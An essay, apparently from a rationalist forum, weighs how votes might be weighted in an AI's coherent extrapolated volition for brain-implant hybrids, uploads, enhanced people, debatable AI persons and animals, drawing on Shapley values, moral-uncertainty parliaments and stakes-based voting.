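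*Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (2016) discusses patients who remain conscious and able to function, although impaired, after surgeons have detached an entire hemisphere of their brain. Weighting votes by the amount of biological tissue a person thinks with would halve these patients' votes, which would be outrageous. Measuring the share of tissue instead would protect them, because everything they still think with is biological. But if such a patient later accepted an implant that did the work of the missing hemisphere, the treatment would reduce her weight from 1 to perhaps 0.5.

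The same paper describes the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time, leaving the other awake. It argues that if having a mind depends only on the intrinsic physical properties of something like a brain, a typical brain hosts many minds at once. On that view, we could not even determine how many voters there were by examining the tissue.

Counting computation at least comes closer to measuring thinking. If the stroke patient's brain performs 60 operations for every 40 in his implant, his biological share is 0.6. If a software update then makes the implant do every calculation twice to catch errors, his share falls to 60/140, or 0.43, although he has the same thoughts as before. A more efficient chip, which needed fewer operations for the same work, would raise his share. It is also unclear what activity in a neuron corresponds to one operation of a chip.

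A third possibility is to measure how much each part contributes to the result. The natural test is to remove a part and see what changes, but this can count the same contribution twice. Suppose the man needs both his brain and his implant to reach a decision. Removing either one stops him from deciding, so each seems to contribute 100%, for a total of 200%.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids this. One starts with nothing, adds the parts one at a time, and gives each part credit for the difference it makes when it arrives. One then takes the average over every possible order:

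| Order | Brain adds | Implant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Brain first, then implant | 0 | 1 |
| Implant first, then brain | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The method also works in the opposite case, where either part could decide alone. Removing one part then changes nothing, so the removal test gives neither part any credit, but the Shapley value is again a half for each.

The shares now add up to 1, but they depend on what counts as a part. Suppose the implant consists of two chips and the man needs both of them as well as his brain. Each of the three parts arrives last in a third of the possible orders, so his brain gets 1/3. If the implant counts as one part and his two hemispheres count as separate parts, and he needs all three, his biological share is 2/3. A manufacturer could therefore change its customers' votes by describing the same implant as a different number of parts.

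The implant's share also depends on whether we measure the man's ability to decide or the source of his wishes. He may be unable to decide anything without the implant while everything he cares about still comes from his brain and his life before the stroke. The implant would then get half the credit for his decisions but almost none for his wishes. The source of his wishes seems the right measure for a volition, since extrapolation gives everyone extra thinking power anyway.

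Testing where the wishes come from would also deal with the company that adjusts its customers' opinions. In its model of the man, the AI could replace the implant with an equally capable one from another maker and see whether he still wanted the same things. If he did not, the AI could extrapolate him without the company's influence and give him a full vote. This would be better than cutting his vote to 0.4, which would punish him and still leave the company with 0.4 of a vote.

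### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Some people hope to replace their brains altogether. According to *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replacing the nervous system with technology is central to leading versions of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

Imagine a schoolteacher with a slow disease of the brain. Every month for 100 months, her doctors replace 1% of her original neurons with artificial ones that respond to every signal exactly as the old ones did. Her husband notices no difference. She gives the same answers to every question, and when the AI extrapolates her, she wants outcome A at the end as she did at the beginning. Assume that she is otherwise perfectly average, and that the resemblance formula uses the 10-point unit and s = 5. Her weight then depends on the scheme:

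| Neurons replaced | Biological share of neurons | Resemblance, counting machine parts | Resemblance in behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |

If everyone in the population had the same treatment at the same time, counting biological neurons would make no difference for 99 months. Each person would have 0.01 of a vote by then, but A and B would be in the same proportion as with whole votes. A month later every weight would be 0, even though everyone's preferences were unchanged. The weighted sum would then be 0 for every outcome, so the AI would have no basis for choosing.

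A defender of biological weights could say that the teacher's artificial neurons may produce the right answers without any experience, and that something that experiences nothing does not really want anything. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) disagree in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They hold that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the system has the right computational structure, and they list the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block among those whose views they reject.

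Biological weights raise a further difficulty for anyone who wants to use CEV, because the AI would extrapolate people's votes on a computer. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that people make their judgments using "hidden superpowers of carbon atoms" that silicon cannot match. He thought the AI would then find that it could not predict human moral judgments, and the attempt would fail early and harmlessly. If the AI can predict them, a silicon model is good enough to work out an unmodified human's vote. A defender of biological weights can reply that the model only describes a living person's wishes, as a model of a storm describes rain without being wet. But then the objection to the teacher is that she may have no experiences, and counting her neurons is a poor way to determine whether she does.

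*3. Uploading*, an essay on LessWrong, gives no weight to what a mind is made of. An upload, meaning a working computer model of a particular person's brain, inherits that person's single vote, and any copies have to share it. The writer denies being a "carbon-chauvinist" and expects uploads to resent second-class citizenship as much as anyone would. Under a similar rule, the teacher would keep her whole vote because there is still only one of her.

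The writer thinks uploading without aligned AI is more likely to end in disaster than AI without uploading, because people who can make themselves vastly cleverer would probably exploit everyone else. To prevent this, the writer proposes a legal system run by an even cleverer AI. That seems more sensible than giving uploads a smaller vote, which would not stop them from breaking the law.

### Two principles against discrimination

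Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose two principles that are relevant here. Under these principles, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of (*substrate non-discrimination*) or only in how they came into existence (*ontogeny non-discrimination*). Bostrom and Shulman cite earlier works for both principles, including one by Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

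If the artificial neurons preserve the teacher's experience, the first principle protects her. The second covers the two women with the same memory, one born with it and one edited. A commenter on Wei Dai's post made a proposal that openly went against the second principle. The commenter would have started with naturally born adults and excluded anyone born through IVF, at least until the first round voted to admit them, in order to keep out people manufactured to swing the vote. Another commenter called this terrible because it would admit people with all kinds of random mutations and exclude those whose genes someone had carefully chosen. A third objected to excluding people who were not perceptibly different.

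Someone who favours graded votes can accept both principles and reply that a vote in humanity's volition does not measure moral status. A Norwegian matters as much as a Dane but cannot vote in Danish parliamentary elections. If votes did follow moral status, there would be no reason to cap them at one, because some digital minds might have higher moral status than humans, like the "super-patients" in Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021).

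Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that equal status does not always require equal treatment. For instance, they suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them, even if similar minds with a different origin had full rights.

The principles therefore allow fractional votes but don't give the designers a reason to use them, and the other available reasons fit the stroke patient badly. He did not have a stroke in order to influence the vote. The Norwegian has his own parliament and the summer residents have another home, but the patient will live under the same AI as everyone else and has no other AI to follow his wishes. The remaining argument is that if the AI is to follow humanity's volition and he is only partly human, perhaps he should have only part of a vote. This relies heavily on the word "humanity", which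 people chose when nobody doubted who was human and could have replaced with "everybody" without changing whom they meant.

### Before or after extrapolation

These scores all describe beings as they are today, but the AI would combine what they would want after extrapolation. In Arbital's version, extrapolated people would know everything the AI knew and think as fast as it did, which no unmodified human has ever done. Yudkowsky thinks that extrapolating far enough might produce something too powerful and alien for the original person to understand.

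If the designers compared extrapolated people with an ordinary human prototype, unmodified humans would score badly along with everyone else. People's relative weights would depend on how the extrapolation worked. If it brought everybody to the same level of memory, the enhanced woman would be as far from the prototype as her unmodified neighbours and would have the same weight. If it instead moved everyone 20 units and left her 3 units ahead, her neighbours would be 20 units from the prototype and she would be 23. At s = 5, her weight would be exp(−(23² − 20²)/25) of a neighbour's, or about 0.006. Before extrapolation, the same 3-unit gap gave her 0.70 of an average neighbour's weight.

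The designers could also extrapolate the prototype. Yudkowsky mentions an "idealized generic human" that the AI might extrapolate from if the first attempt at CEV turned out badly, and such a figure could also serve as a standard for weights. But once everyone knew the same facts and thought equally fast, they would differ mainly in what they wanted. If the prototype wanted A, hybrids who wanted B would get less weight for wanting B. The AI would be weighting people by how far they agreed with the prototype, so it could consult the prototype alone.

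Scoring people before extrapolation avoids this, but it gives them larger votes for having traits they hope to lose. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human" (what we are) from "humane" (what we, being human, wish we were), and he wants the extrapolation to include both. Fred, for example, hopes to become someone who does not hate. Suppose a woman with the same hope has thought about it for years and had her capacity for hatred removed. Because ordinary people can hate, she is now further from the prototype than Fred and would have a smaller vote, even though the AI is trying to find out what people like Fred would want if they were more like her.

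## Weights by how likely a being is to belong to humanity

Scores like these assume that being human comes in degrees. A designer might instead think that the stroke patient either belongs to humanity or doesn't, but be unsure which. If she is 40% confident that he belongs, she could give him 0.4 of a vote. His weight would then equal her *credence*, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.4 in a broad definition of "human" that includes everyone, 0.4 in a biological definition that leaves out hybrids, and 0.2 in a strict definition that includes only unmodified humans. Unmodified humans fit every definition, so they get a weight of 1. Enhanced people fit the broad and biological definitions and get 0.8, while hybrids fit only the broad one and get 0.4. These are the same weights as before, but they now reflect doubt about who is human.

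People sometimes reason this way about animals. Someone might think a chicken is equally likely to matter two thirds as much as a human or one tenth as much, and settle on the average, about 38%. *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, a Reducing Suffering essay on comparing the interests of different species, uses this example to warn against such averages, for a reason that also applies to hybrids.

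### Schwitzgebel's dilemma

In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) considers credence weights for AI systems. A system has debatable personhood if people could reasonably think either that it deserves the same moral consideration as a human or that it deserves far less. He expects engineers to build such systems before anyone settles what consciousness is. Current theories range from those on which even fundamental particles are conscious to those on which dogs might not be.

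If people refuse these systems full rights, they may be enslaving and killing persons. Suppose a robot has a 15% chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. Schwitzgebel likens deleting it to pay for a Disney subscription to getting the subscription by rolling a die, when somebody nearby will die if it lands on 1. But full rights are dangerous too. If a building were on fire, with six such robots in one room and five humans in another, rescuers who could reach only one room would have to save the robots.

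The obvious compromise is to count each robot as 0.15 of a person. Rescuers would then save five humans over six robots, which count for only 0.9, but would save 34 robots over the five humans. Each robot would also get 15% of a vote. This seems to be the closest thing in print to a vote weighted by credence, and Schwitzgebel rejects it. It would make the robots second-class citizens if they are persons. If they are not, rescuers may still let people die to save machines, and a large number of machines could do great damage even with 15% of a vote each.

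A weight of 0.15 is wrong whether or not the robots are persons, but that doesn't by itself make it a bad choice. An investor who splits her savings between two companies knows that putting everything into one of them would earn more, but splitting may still be sensible because she doesn't know which one. However, the investor is hedging with her own money, while designers who give a hybrid 0.4 of a vote are hedging with the hybrid's vote.

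Schwitzgebel's own proposal, developed with Mara Garza, is to avoid creating AIs whose claim to human-like consideration is unclear. He admits that this could block valuable technology. The proposal also would not help the stroke patient, who already exists and needs the implant to think.

Another approach uses probability only to decide whom to include, as Moret does with beings that might be sentient, because some chance of harming them is worse than none. That is a good reason to give such a being some weight, but it doesn't show that the being should get as much as everyone else. Applied to membership in humanity, the same rule would give every hybrid and enhanced person a whole vote, and B would win.

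Recent research on digital minds has not filled the gap. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, covered only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. It left out lesser minds to avoid complications from disagreements about large populations of them. That was reasonable for a survey, but we can learn little from the forecasts about beings who might get fractional votes.

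### What the credence is about

The stroke patient also differs from Schwitzgebel's robot in that nobody doubts that he is a person. Schwitzgebel is broadly sympathetic to giving full personhood to all human beings from birth until they permanently lose consciousness. The designers may know everything about the patient's brain and implant and still be unsure whether to call him human, but it is not obvious what they would then be uncertain about.

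*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, a philosophy paper, gives the example of "heavier than", which people used before Newton without distinguishing mass from weight. This caused no trouble on the Earth's surface, where an object with more mass also weighs more. But a rock on the moon can have more mass than a rock on Earth and weigh less, and the old usage doesn't determine which is heavier. "Human" may be a similar word. Until now, everyone born to human parents has also had a living human brain, so nobody has needed to decide which of these matters.

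The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that even vague words have exact boundaries, which we cannot discover. If he is right, the designers' credence is about a hidden fact. The paper calls this "beyond belief". There may be facts about the inside of a black hole that nobody can ever learn, but if we know all about Joe's income, assets and debts and still can't say whether he is rich, there is probably nothing left to find out.

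If there is no hidden fact about whether the patient is human, a credence of 0.4 might mean that "he is human" is 0.4 true. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, discusses a theory of this kind by Nicholas Smith, on which a person's degree of belief is the average degree of truth across the possibilities. Suppose doctors think it equally likely that the implant does 30% of the patient's thinking and that it does 60%. If "he is human" would be 0.8 true in the first case and 0.4 true in the second, their credence should be 0.6.

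Keefe objects that people who agree on all the facts can still differ in their degrees of belief. Looking at the same fairly tall man, Bob may be more inclined than Cam to call him tall. Smith's theory would give them the same degree of belief, because it uses the actual degree of truth and ignores what each of them thinks it is. If Keefe is right, a weight based on a designer's credence partly measures how readily she applies the word "human". And if the patient really is human to degree 0.4, his weight is not a hedge, because no discovery could show that he should have had a whole vote or none. The designers would again have to measure degrees of humanness, with the same difficulty of choosing features and units.

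The best reply is probably that the credence is about which definition of "human" people would endorse on reflection. Reducing Suffering allows a similar reading for people who don't believe in objective moral truths, in which the probability is their chance of adopting a view after learning and thinking more. Which definition people would endorse can be uncertain even if "human" has no exact boundary, and this reading fits extrapolated volition well.

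It also makes credence weights look temporary. If the AI can extrapolate people's views about A and B, it can presumably extrapolate their views about who is human and stop relying on the designers' guess. But it has to know whose views to extrapolate, because unmodified humans might settle on the strict definition after long reflection while hybrids settled on the broad one. The designers' 0.4 would also have to mean a 40% chance that people will agree on the broad definition. If the AI were certain that 40% of people would endorse it and 60% never would, the 0.4 would measure disagreement rather than uncertainty.

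### Acting on three definitions

Credence weights can also give a result that is quite likely to be wrong. The table shows who wins under each definition if everyone cares equally strongly.

| Definition | Credence | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.4 | 100 | 110 | B |
| Biological | 0.4 | 100 | 60 | A |
| Strict | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | A |
| Credence weights | – | 100 | 68 | A |

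With credence weights, A wins every time, even though there is a 40% chance that humanity as a whole prefers B. So a hybrid with 0.4 of a vote does not have a 40% chance of getting what a full member would get.

This happens because the designers' doubts apply to whole groups. If one hybrid belongs to humanity, they all do. Suppose instead that membership depended on an unknown fact about each person, so that each enhanced person had a separate 80% chance of belonging and each hybrid a separate 40% chance. B's true total would then usually be between 59 and 77 and would almost never reach 100, so credence weights would nearly always pick the right winner.

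Credence weights can be defended even when doubts apply to whole groups, because some mistakes are bigger than others. If the AI chooses A and the broad definition is right, it goes against a majority of 10 votes. If it chooses B, it goes against a majority of 40 votes under the biological definition and 100 under the strict one. Weighted by the credence in each definition, the average loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 votes for choosing A and 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 36 votes for choosing B.

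The same reasoning can disadvantage hybrids and enhanced people. Suppose the designers become 90% sure of the broad definition and give the strict one the other 10%. B's total is then 0.9 × 110 = 99, so A, the unmodified humans' choice, still wins by one vote. Few people who were 90% sure that everyone belonged would expect that result.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares several ways to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. These methods can also be used when one is unsure which definition of "human" is right.

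The simplest method is to act on the most likely definition. Here the broad and biological definitions are tied, and they give opposite results. Newberry and Ord point out that this method depends on how one divides theories into versions. Someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, but splits that credence equally among ten versions of it, would have to follow a rival theory with a credence of 10%. Similarly, if the designers split the broad definition into two versions with 0.2 each, one based on having human parents and one on having grown up among humans, the biological definition becomes the most likely and A wins.

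The designers could avoid this by choosing the outcome that is most likely to be right, which is A, with a probability of 60%. If they were 90% sure of the broad definition, they would choose B. This method ignores how much is at stake under each definition, which may be a fault or an advantage depending on one's view of the 99 to 100 result.

In a lottery, the AI would pick a definition at random, with chances equal to the credences. It would pick B 40% of the time, so each hybrid would have a 0.4 chance of a whole vote. But the lottery would pick the wrong definition 48% of the time (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4), compared with 40% if the AI always picked A. One might accept the extra mistakes to give the hybrids a chance, though if the choice is permanent, those who lose the draw will never get another chance.

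Newberry and Ord prefer a parliament, a version of Bostrom's proposal for rival ethical theories. The broad and biological definitions would each have 40 imaginary delegates, and the strict definition would have 20. The delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

If A and B are the only options, A wins by 60 to 40. But there might also be a compromise, C, that gives each unmodified human 75% of what they want and everyone else 30%.

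| Definition | A | B | Lottery: 60% A, 40% B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 | 110 | 104 | 108 |
| Biological | 100 | 60 | 84 | 93 |
| Strict | 100 | 0 | 60 | 75 |

All the delegates prefer C to the lottery, so they have reason to agree on C. With credence weights, C would score only 75 + 0.3 × 68 = 95.4 and A would win with 100, so the hybrids and enhanced people would get nothing, whereas the parliament gives them something. Newberry and Ord think a good method should be able to find such compromises, which averaging tends to miss.

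A parliament also limits the influence of extreme definitions. If the designers give 0.1% credence to a definition that counts some enormous mind as a million people, credence weights give that mind about 1,000 votes, enough to outvote everyone else in the example. In the parliament, that definition would have a tenth of a delegate.

But a parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the delegates of the broad definition rank three outcomes X, Y, Z, those of the biological definition rank them Z, X, Y, and those of the strict definition rank them Y, Z, X. X then beats Y by 80 to 20, Y beats Z by 60 to 40, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. If the AI compares the outcomes two at a time, the result may depend on which pair comes first. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect. Deciding everything at once would avoid it, but they think the bargaining would then be too complicated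 to give much practical guidance.

### The two-envelope problem

Averaging also gives different results depending on the unit when the definitions disagree about how much a hybrid counts, and not just about whether he belongs. Suppose the designers think it equally likely that a hybrid counts as much as an unmodified human and that he counts a tenth as much. His average weight is 0.55 of a human. If they measure in hybrids instead, an unmodified human counts for either one hybrid or ten, which averages to 5.5. A hybrid then counts for 1/5.5 of a human, or about 0.18.

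The choice of unit can decide a vote even when the designers' beliefs stay the same. If 300 hybrids disagree with 100 unmodified humans, the hybrids win by 165 to 100 when the human is the unit, but the humans win by 550 to 300 when the hybrid is.

The problem resembles an old puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one. The other seems equally likely to hold half as much or double, which averages 1.25 times what you have, so you should swap. But the same argument would then justify swapping back.

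In Reducing Suffering's version, you can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. You think it equally likely that each elephant counts as much as the human and that each counts a quarter as much, because it has a quarter as many neurons. (According to the essay, this neuron figure is out of date.) Helping the elephants has an expected value of 1.25 if you measure in units of helping the human, but helping the human has an expected value of 1.25 if you measure in units of helping the elephants.

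The essay's answer depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the designers agree on what a vote should measure and lack only a fact, they can safely average the possible weights. Suppose they weight people by the share of their wishes that comes from their own brain, and a scan is equally likely to show that the patient's share is 0.1 or 1. An unmodified human's share is 1 whatever the scan shows, so the patient's weight before the scan should be 0.55.

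If the designers are unsure what a vote should measure, there is no such fixed point. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 1,000 would not change what that view recommends, but it would make that view dominate the average. The essay concludes that any such average relies on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Some people who compare the welfare of animals reply that the human should always be the unit, because we know from our own experience how bad a burn feels and are unsure only how closely a chicken's experience resembles ours. Critics answer that an intelligent alien could say the same about its own experience. If each designer used his own kind as the unit, an unmodified designer would give hybrids a weight of 0.55 and, oddly, a hybrid designer would give his own kind only 0.18. The reply also works better for pain than for votes, because nobody knows from experience how much a vote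 in humanity's volition is worth.

Votes have one advantage over pain, which is that total influence over the AI is fixed. The designers could therefore calculate each group's share of that influence under each definition and average the shares. With 100 unmodified humans and 100 hybrids, the hybrids' share is 50% if they count equally and about 9% if they count a tenth as much. The average is just under 30%, which gives each hybrid about 0.42 of a human's weight. That weight ranges between the two answers to the puzzle, from nearly 0.55 if hybrids are very rare to nearly 0.18 if they vastly outnumber unmodified humans.

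This is a form of *normalisation*, which means rescaling views to combine them, and it still requires choosing to give every definition the same total influence. It also makes a hybrid's weight depend on how many other hybrids there are, which the hybrid may reasonably think has nothing to do with how human they are.

The essay favors a parliament here too, in which each faction uses a different weight and the factions bargain over how to divide resources, without needing to agree on a unit. That works well for a budget, since each faction can spend its part as it likes, but A and B cannot be divided. Unless somebody finds a compromise like C, the larger faction will win. If the designers' credence is evenly split, the two factions will be equal and the parliament will not reach a decision.

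## Weights by mental capacity, moral status or stakes

Several philosophers think that being human is the wrong thing to measure. If people matter more than flies because people can plan, reflect and care about one another, the designers could weight beings by those abilities. A hybrid who thinks and feels as well as anyone else would then get a whole vote, however much of his brain was artificial. Alternatively, the designers could weight each being by how much it stands to gain or lose, whatever kind of being it is.

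### Kagan's hierarchy

Many writers on animal ethics hold that the same harm matters equally whoever suffers it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan calls them unitarians. A unitarian may still save a man before a dog, but only because the man has more to lose. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan defends the rival view that the man also has a higher moral status, so his loss would count for more even if the dog's were just as large.

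Kagan argues that the features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. These features are mostly psychological. Ouyang's critique, *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (2024), describes them as capacities that an individual has, might come to have, or could have had.

Kagan discusses how much a being's interests should count in moral decisions, so using his hierarchy to set votes would go further than he does. The resulting votes would differ sharply from votes weighted by biological tissue. The stroke patient's implant would raise his weight because it restores his ability to reason. The enhanced woman might get more than one vote.

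Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, and finds the idea humbling but not unacceptable. It would be harder to accept in a vote, where the 60 enhanced people could outvote the 50 hybrids and 100 unmodified humans combined if each enhanced person had more than 2.5 votes.

Two other consequences trouble him more. People with very severe cognitive impairments would have a lower status than other people. He softens this by giving them some credit because they could have been persons, which places them above animals with similar minds. But the enhanced woman's neighbours could then ask for credit too, since their parents could have enhanced them by gene editing.

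Ordinary adults also differ in mental capacity, so some would have a slightly lower status than others. Kagan thinks these differences are trivial compared with the gap between a person and a fly. They would rarely change the result of a vote. If A had 100 supporters who each counted for 1.02 and B had 110 who each counted for 0.98, B would still win by 107.8 to 102.

For readers who still dislike the idea, he suggests a "limited hierarchy" with perhaps half a dozen levels. Moral rules have to suit people with limited knowledge and willpower, and the more levels there are, the more often people will put someone on the wrong one. All ordinary adults would share a level. People would normally place an animal by its species, with exceptions only for unmistakable cases, such as a golden retriever that began to write poetry after taking a miraculous vitamin.

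The enhanced woman and the stroke patient would probably share a level with everyone else, and B would win by 110 to 100. But this argument for few levels depends on people being bad at measuring minds. An AI that could model people well enough to extrapolate their volition could presumably measure their capacities too, and Kagan allows for more levels if moral agents turn out to be better at this than he expects. A designer who wanted to keep ordinary adults equal would need another reason, and the obvious one is that hardly anybody would agree to a scheme in which an AI might give them only 0.97 of a vote.

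One can also reject the hierarchy itself. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on Kagan's book, denies that moral standing ultimately rests on agency, the capacity to act for oneself. If moral standing rests on the capacity to feel instead, having an excellent memory does not raise anyone's status.

### Super-patients and super-beneficiaries

A being might have a larger claim than a human without having a higher status. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status and "super-beneficiary" for one that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. "Super-beneficiary" is a politer term for the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

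Suppose a human enjoys a week's holiday and the benefit counts as 1. If a super-patient with five times a human's status enjoys the same week equally, the benefit counts as 5. A super-beneficiary might have ordinary status but a mind that runs five times as fast at no extra cost. It would get five weeks of enjoyment from the same week, so the benefit would also count as 5. In the weighted sum, the super-patient would have a large w, and the super-beneficiary would normally have a large u.

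An argument against super-patients may therefore not apply to super-beneficiaries. Someone can consistently say that no moral status is higher than a person's, but it is harder to deny that five good weeks are better than one. Super-beneficiaries could also exist without exotic mental powers. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives an example in which the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one.

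The paper suggests a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would lose almost nothing. Humans might still get over 90% of the value they would get from having everything, because the digital minds would create so much wealth. The compromise works well for both sides when they are dividing resources, but it doesn't help them choose between A and B.

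### One threshold or two

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could give anyone a higher moral status than a person's. In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), he treats moral status as a threshold. Everyone who can be accountable for reasons, which roughly means that others can reason with them and hold them responsible, has the same high status. Beings far better than us at this would be more admirable, but they would not have a higher status.

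As a voting rule, this would give a whole vote to everyone above the threshold. The enhanced woman and the stroke patient would both qualify easily. The rule would need an exception for babies, who are not yet accountable for anything but have whole votes in the version of CEV described on Arbital.

Buchanan points out that people already differ a good deal in the capacities that give them their status, and that this doesn't tempt anyone to abandon equality. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects that Buchanan is right. But McMahan thinks enough enhancement might produce a new capacity and not just more of an old one, as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from simpler capacities in animals. The new capacity might bring a second threshold of moral status. He calls the beings above it "supra-persons" and imagines that their minds exceed ours by more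 than ours exceed those of the highest animals.

It is hard to think of a capacity we lack that would matter morally. McMahan suggests, among other capacities, the ability to experience another individual's mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. The two sisters come closest to this among the invented cases. Each may have had the ability while their brains were partly linked, but not after they became a single mind, because there was then no other point of view to share.

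McMahan also suggests how much a supra-person might count for. Suppose we may kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about 1,000 others from being murdered. He thinks saving 950 or 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. Dividing these numbers gives a supra-person a weight of between about 1.05 and 2, which is surprisingly low for a being so far above us. A woman who merely remembers more than her neighbours is not a supra-person, so she would have the same status as them on either philosopher's view.

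McMahan is also suspicious of where the single threshold falls. It puts us above every animal and nobody above us, which he finds "too congenial to be true". An unmodified designer who gives a chimpanzee less weight for having a lesser mind, but refuses to give a greater mind more, has to explain why mental capacity stops mattering at his own level. Buchanan reasonably answers that it makes a large moral difference whether you can reason with someone at all, and that it is hard to see how being even better at reasoning could make a comparable difference. McMahan admits that his own speculations prove nothing.

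Other philosophers disagree about whether radical enhancement would raise or lower a being's moral status. Agar (2012) argues that beings with a higher status than persons are possible and that it would be bad to create them. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, expects enhanced people to gain direct control over their mental states, which would make them less vulnerable and, Gray argues, might lower their status. Designers would have trouble justifying giving a radically enhanced being either more or less than one vote, such as 1.3 or 0.7.

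### Power in proportion to stakes

The designers could also weight votes by stakes instead of ranking beings. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. They define stakes as the effect on a person's interests, understood as human flourishing, so strong feelings alone don't justify extra votes. They think equal votes are right for general elections, where everybody has roughly as much at stake. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes can let people who hardly care overrule those with a great deal to lose.

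They reject Mill's plural voting, but not all unequal voting. Suppose the question is whether to go on making spare parts for implants. Each of the 50 hybrids might have 100 times as much at stake as each of the other 160 people. If votes were weighted by stakes, the hybrids would win by 5,000 to 160. On a question that affected everyone equally, a hybrid would have the same vote as anybody else. Weighting by stakes seems fairer to the stroke patient than giving him 0.4 of a vote on everything, including whether he can go on thinking.

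Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also favor weighting votes by stakes, separately for each decision. They reject a proposal to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Under that proposal, the patient might have to use most of his voting power to keep his implant working, leaving little for other decisions.

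Brighouse and Fleurbaey also show that voting by stakes can pick the best outcome. Let Iᵢ(x) be how well person i fares under outcome x, and let f be a function that can give priority to people who are worse off. Everyone votes for the outcome that is better for them, and person i's vote between A and B has the weight

wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(A)) − f(Iᵢ(B))|

The votes for each option then add up to what its supporters would gain from it, as measured by f. So A wins exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(A)) over everybody is larger than the sum of f(Iᵢ(B)).

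These weights are for ballots that record only which outcome a person prefers. If u already measures how much the person stands to gain, multiplying it by w counts the stakes twice, so a hybrid with 10 times as much at stake would have 100 times the influence.

The choice of f matters a lot if some people live much longer than others. Suppose that the hybrids can expect another 400 years of life and everyone else another 40, and that getting the wrong outcome makes each year a tenth less valuable. An unmodified or enhanced person then has 40 good years under one outcome and the equivalent of 36 under the other, while a hybrid has 400 or 360. In the table, each unmodified or enhanced person has a weight of 1, and each row gives more priority to the worse off than the row above.

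| f(I) | Hybrid's weight | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 100 | 560 | B |
| √I | 3.16 | 100 | 218 | B |
| log I | 1 | 100 | 110 | B |
| −1/I | 0.1 | 100 | 65 | A |

A hybrid gets anything from ten votes to a tenth of a vote, depending only on how f measures the stakes. The designers would have to settle how much priority the worse off deserve before they could count any votes, and people have long disagreed about that. Angell and Huseby would keep such questions of social justice out of the weights and base each voter's weight only on how much the decision affects them.

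If the designers weighted votes by years left to live, as in the first row, they would have to do the same among unmodified humans. A woman with 60 years left would get six times the vote of a man with 10. The man could reply that he cares what happens to his grandchildren, so his stake in the future doesn't end when he dies. That is a good reply, and it also weakens the hybrid's claim to ten votes, since most people care about somebody who will outlive them.

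### Votes for every sentient being

Moret proposes "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which would extrapolate the volition of every being that might be sentient. The AI would do what all these beings would agree they wanted after long thought in better conditions. Squirrels can't think about their values for long. The AI would give its model of a squirrel the knowledge and intelligence to do so, as it would with its model of a person, but nobody knows what such a squirrel would want.

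Moret's main reason is the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. People might spread wild animals to other planets because they like nature, or run enormous simulations containing minds that suffer. Under ordinary CEV, only human sympathy could prevent this, and people tend to care less about beings unlike them. If the victims had votes, their wish not to suffer would count directly.

In Moret's scheme, new beings get a vote when they come into existence. He rejects telling the AI to satisfy whoever will exist after it acts, because it could do that by making vast numbers of minds that are very easy to please. Under his rule, the existing voters decide which minds to create, knowing that those minds will then have votes.

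Arbital gives Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving animals out of the extrapolation. We might be wrong to include them, and if including them is right, extrapolated humans will see this and act on it. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things, such as to become gods and rule over other suffering animals. Vegans can already use their own share of influence to protect animals.

Moret thinks the danger from animals' strange or violent wishes is small, because the potential victims would have votes too and few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape agony. He is less sure that anyone should try his proposal. An AI that went slightly wrong might create huge numbers of digital minds without recognising their suffering. Opponents might also react so badly that animals ended up worse off than under ordinary CEV.

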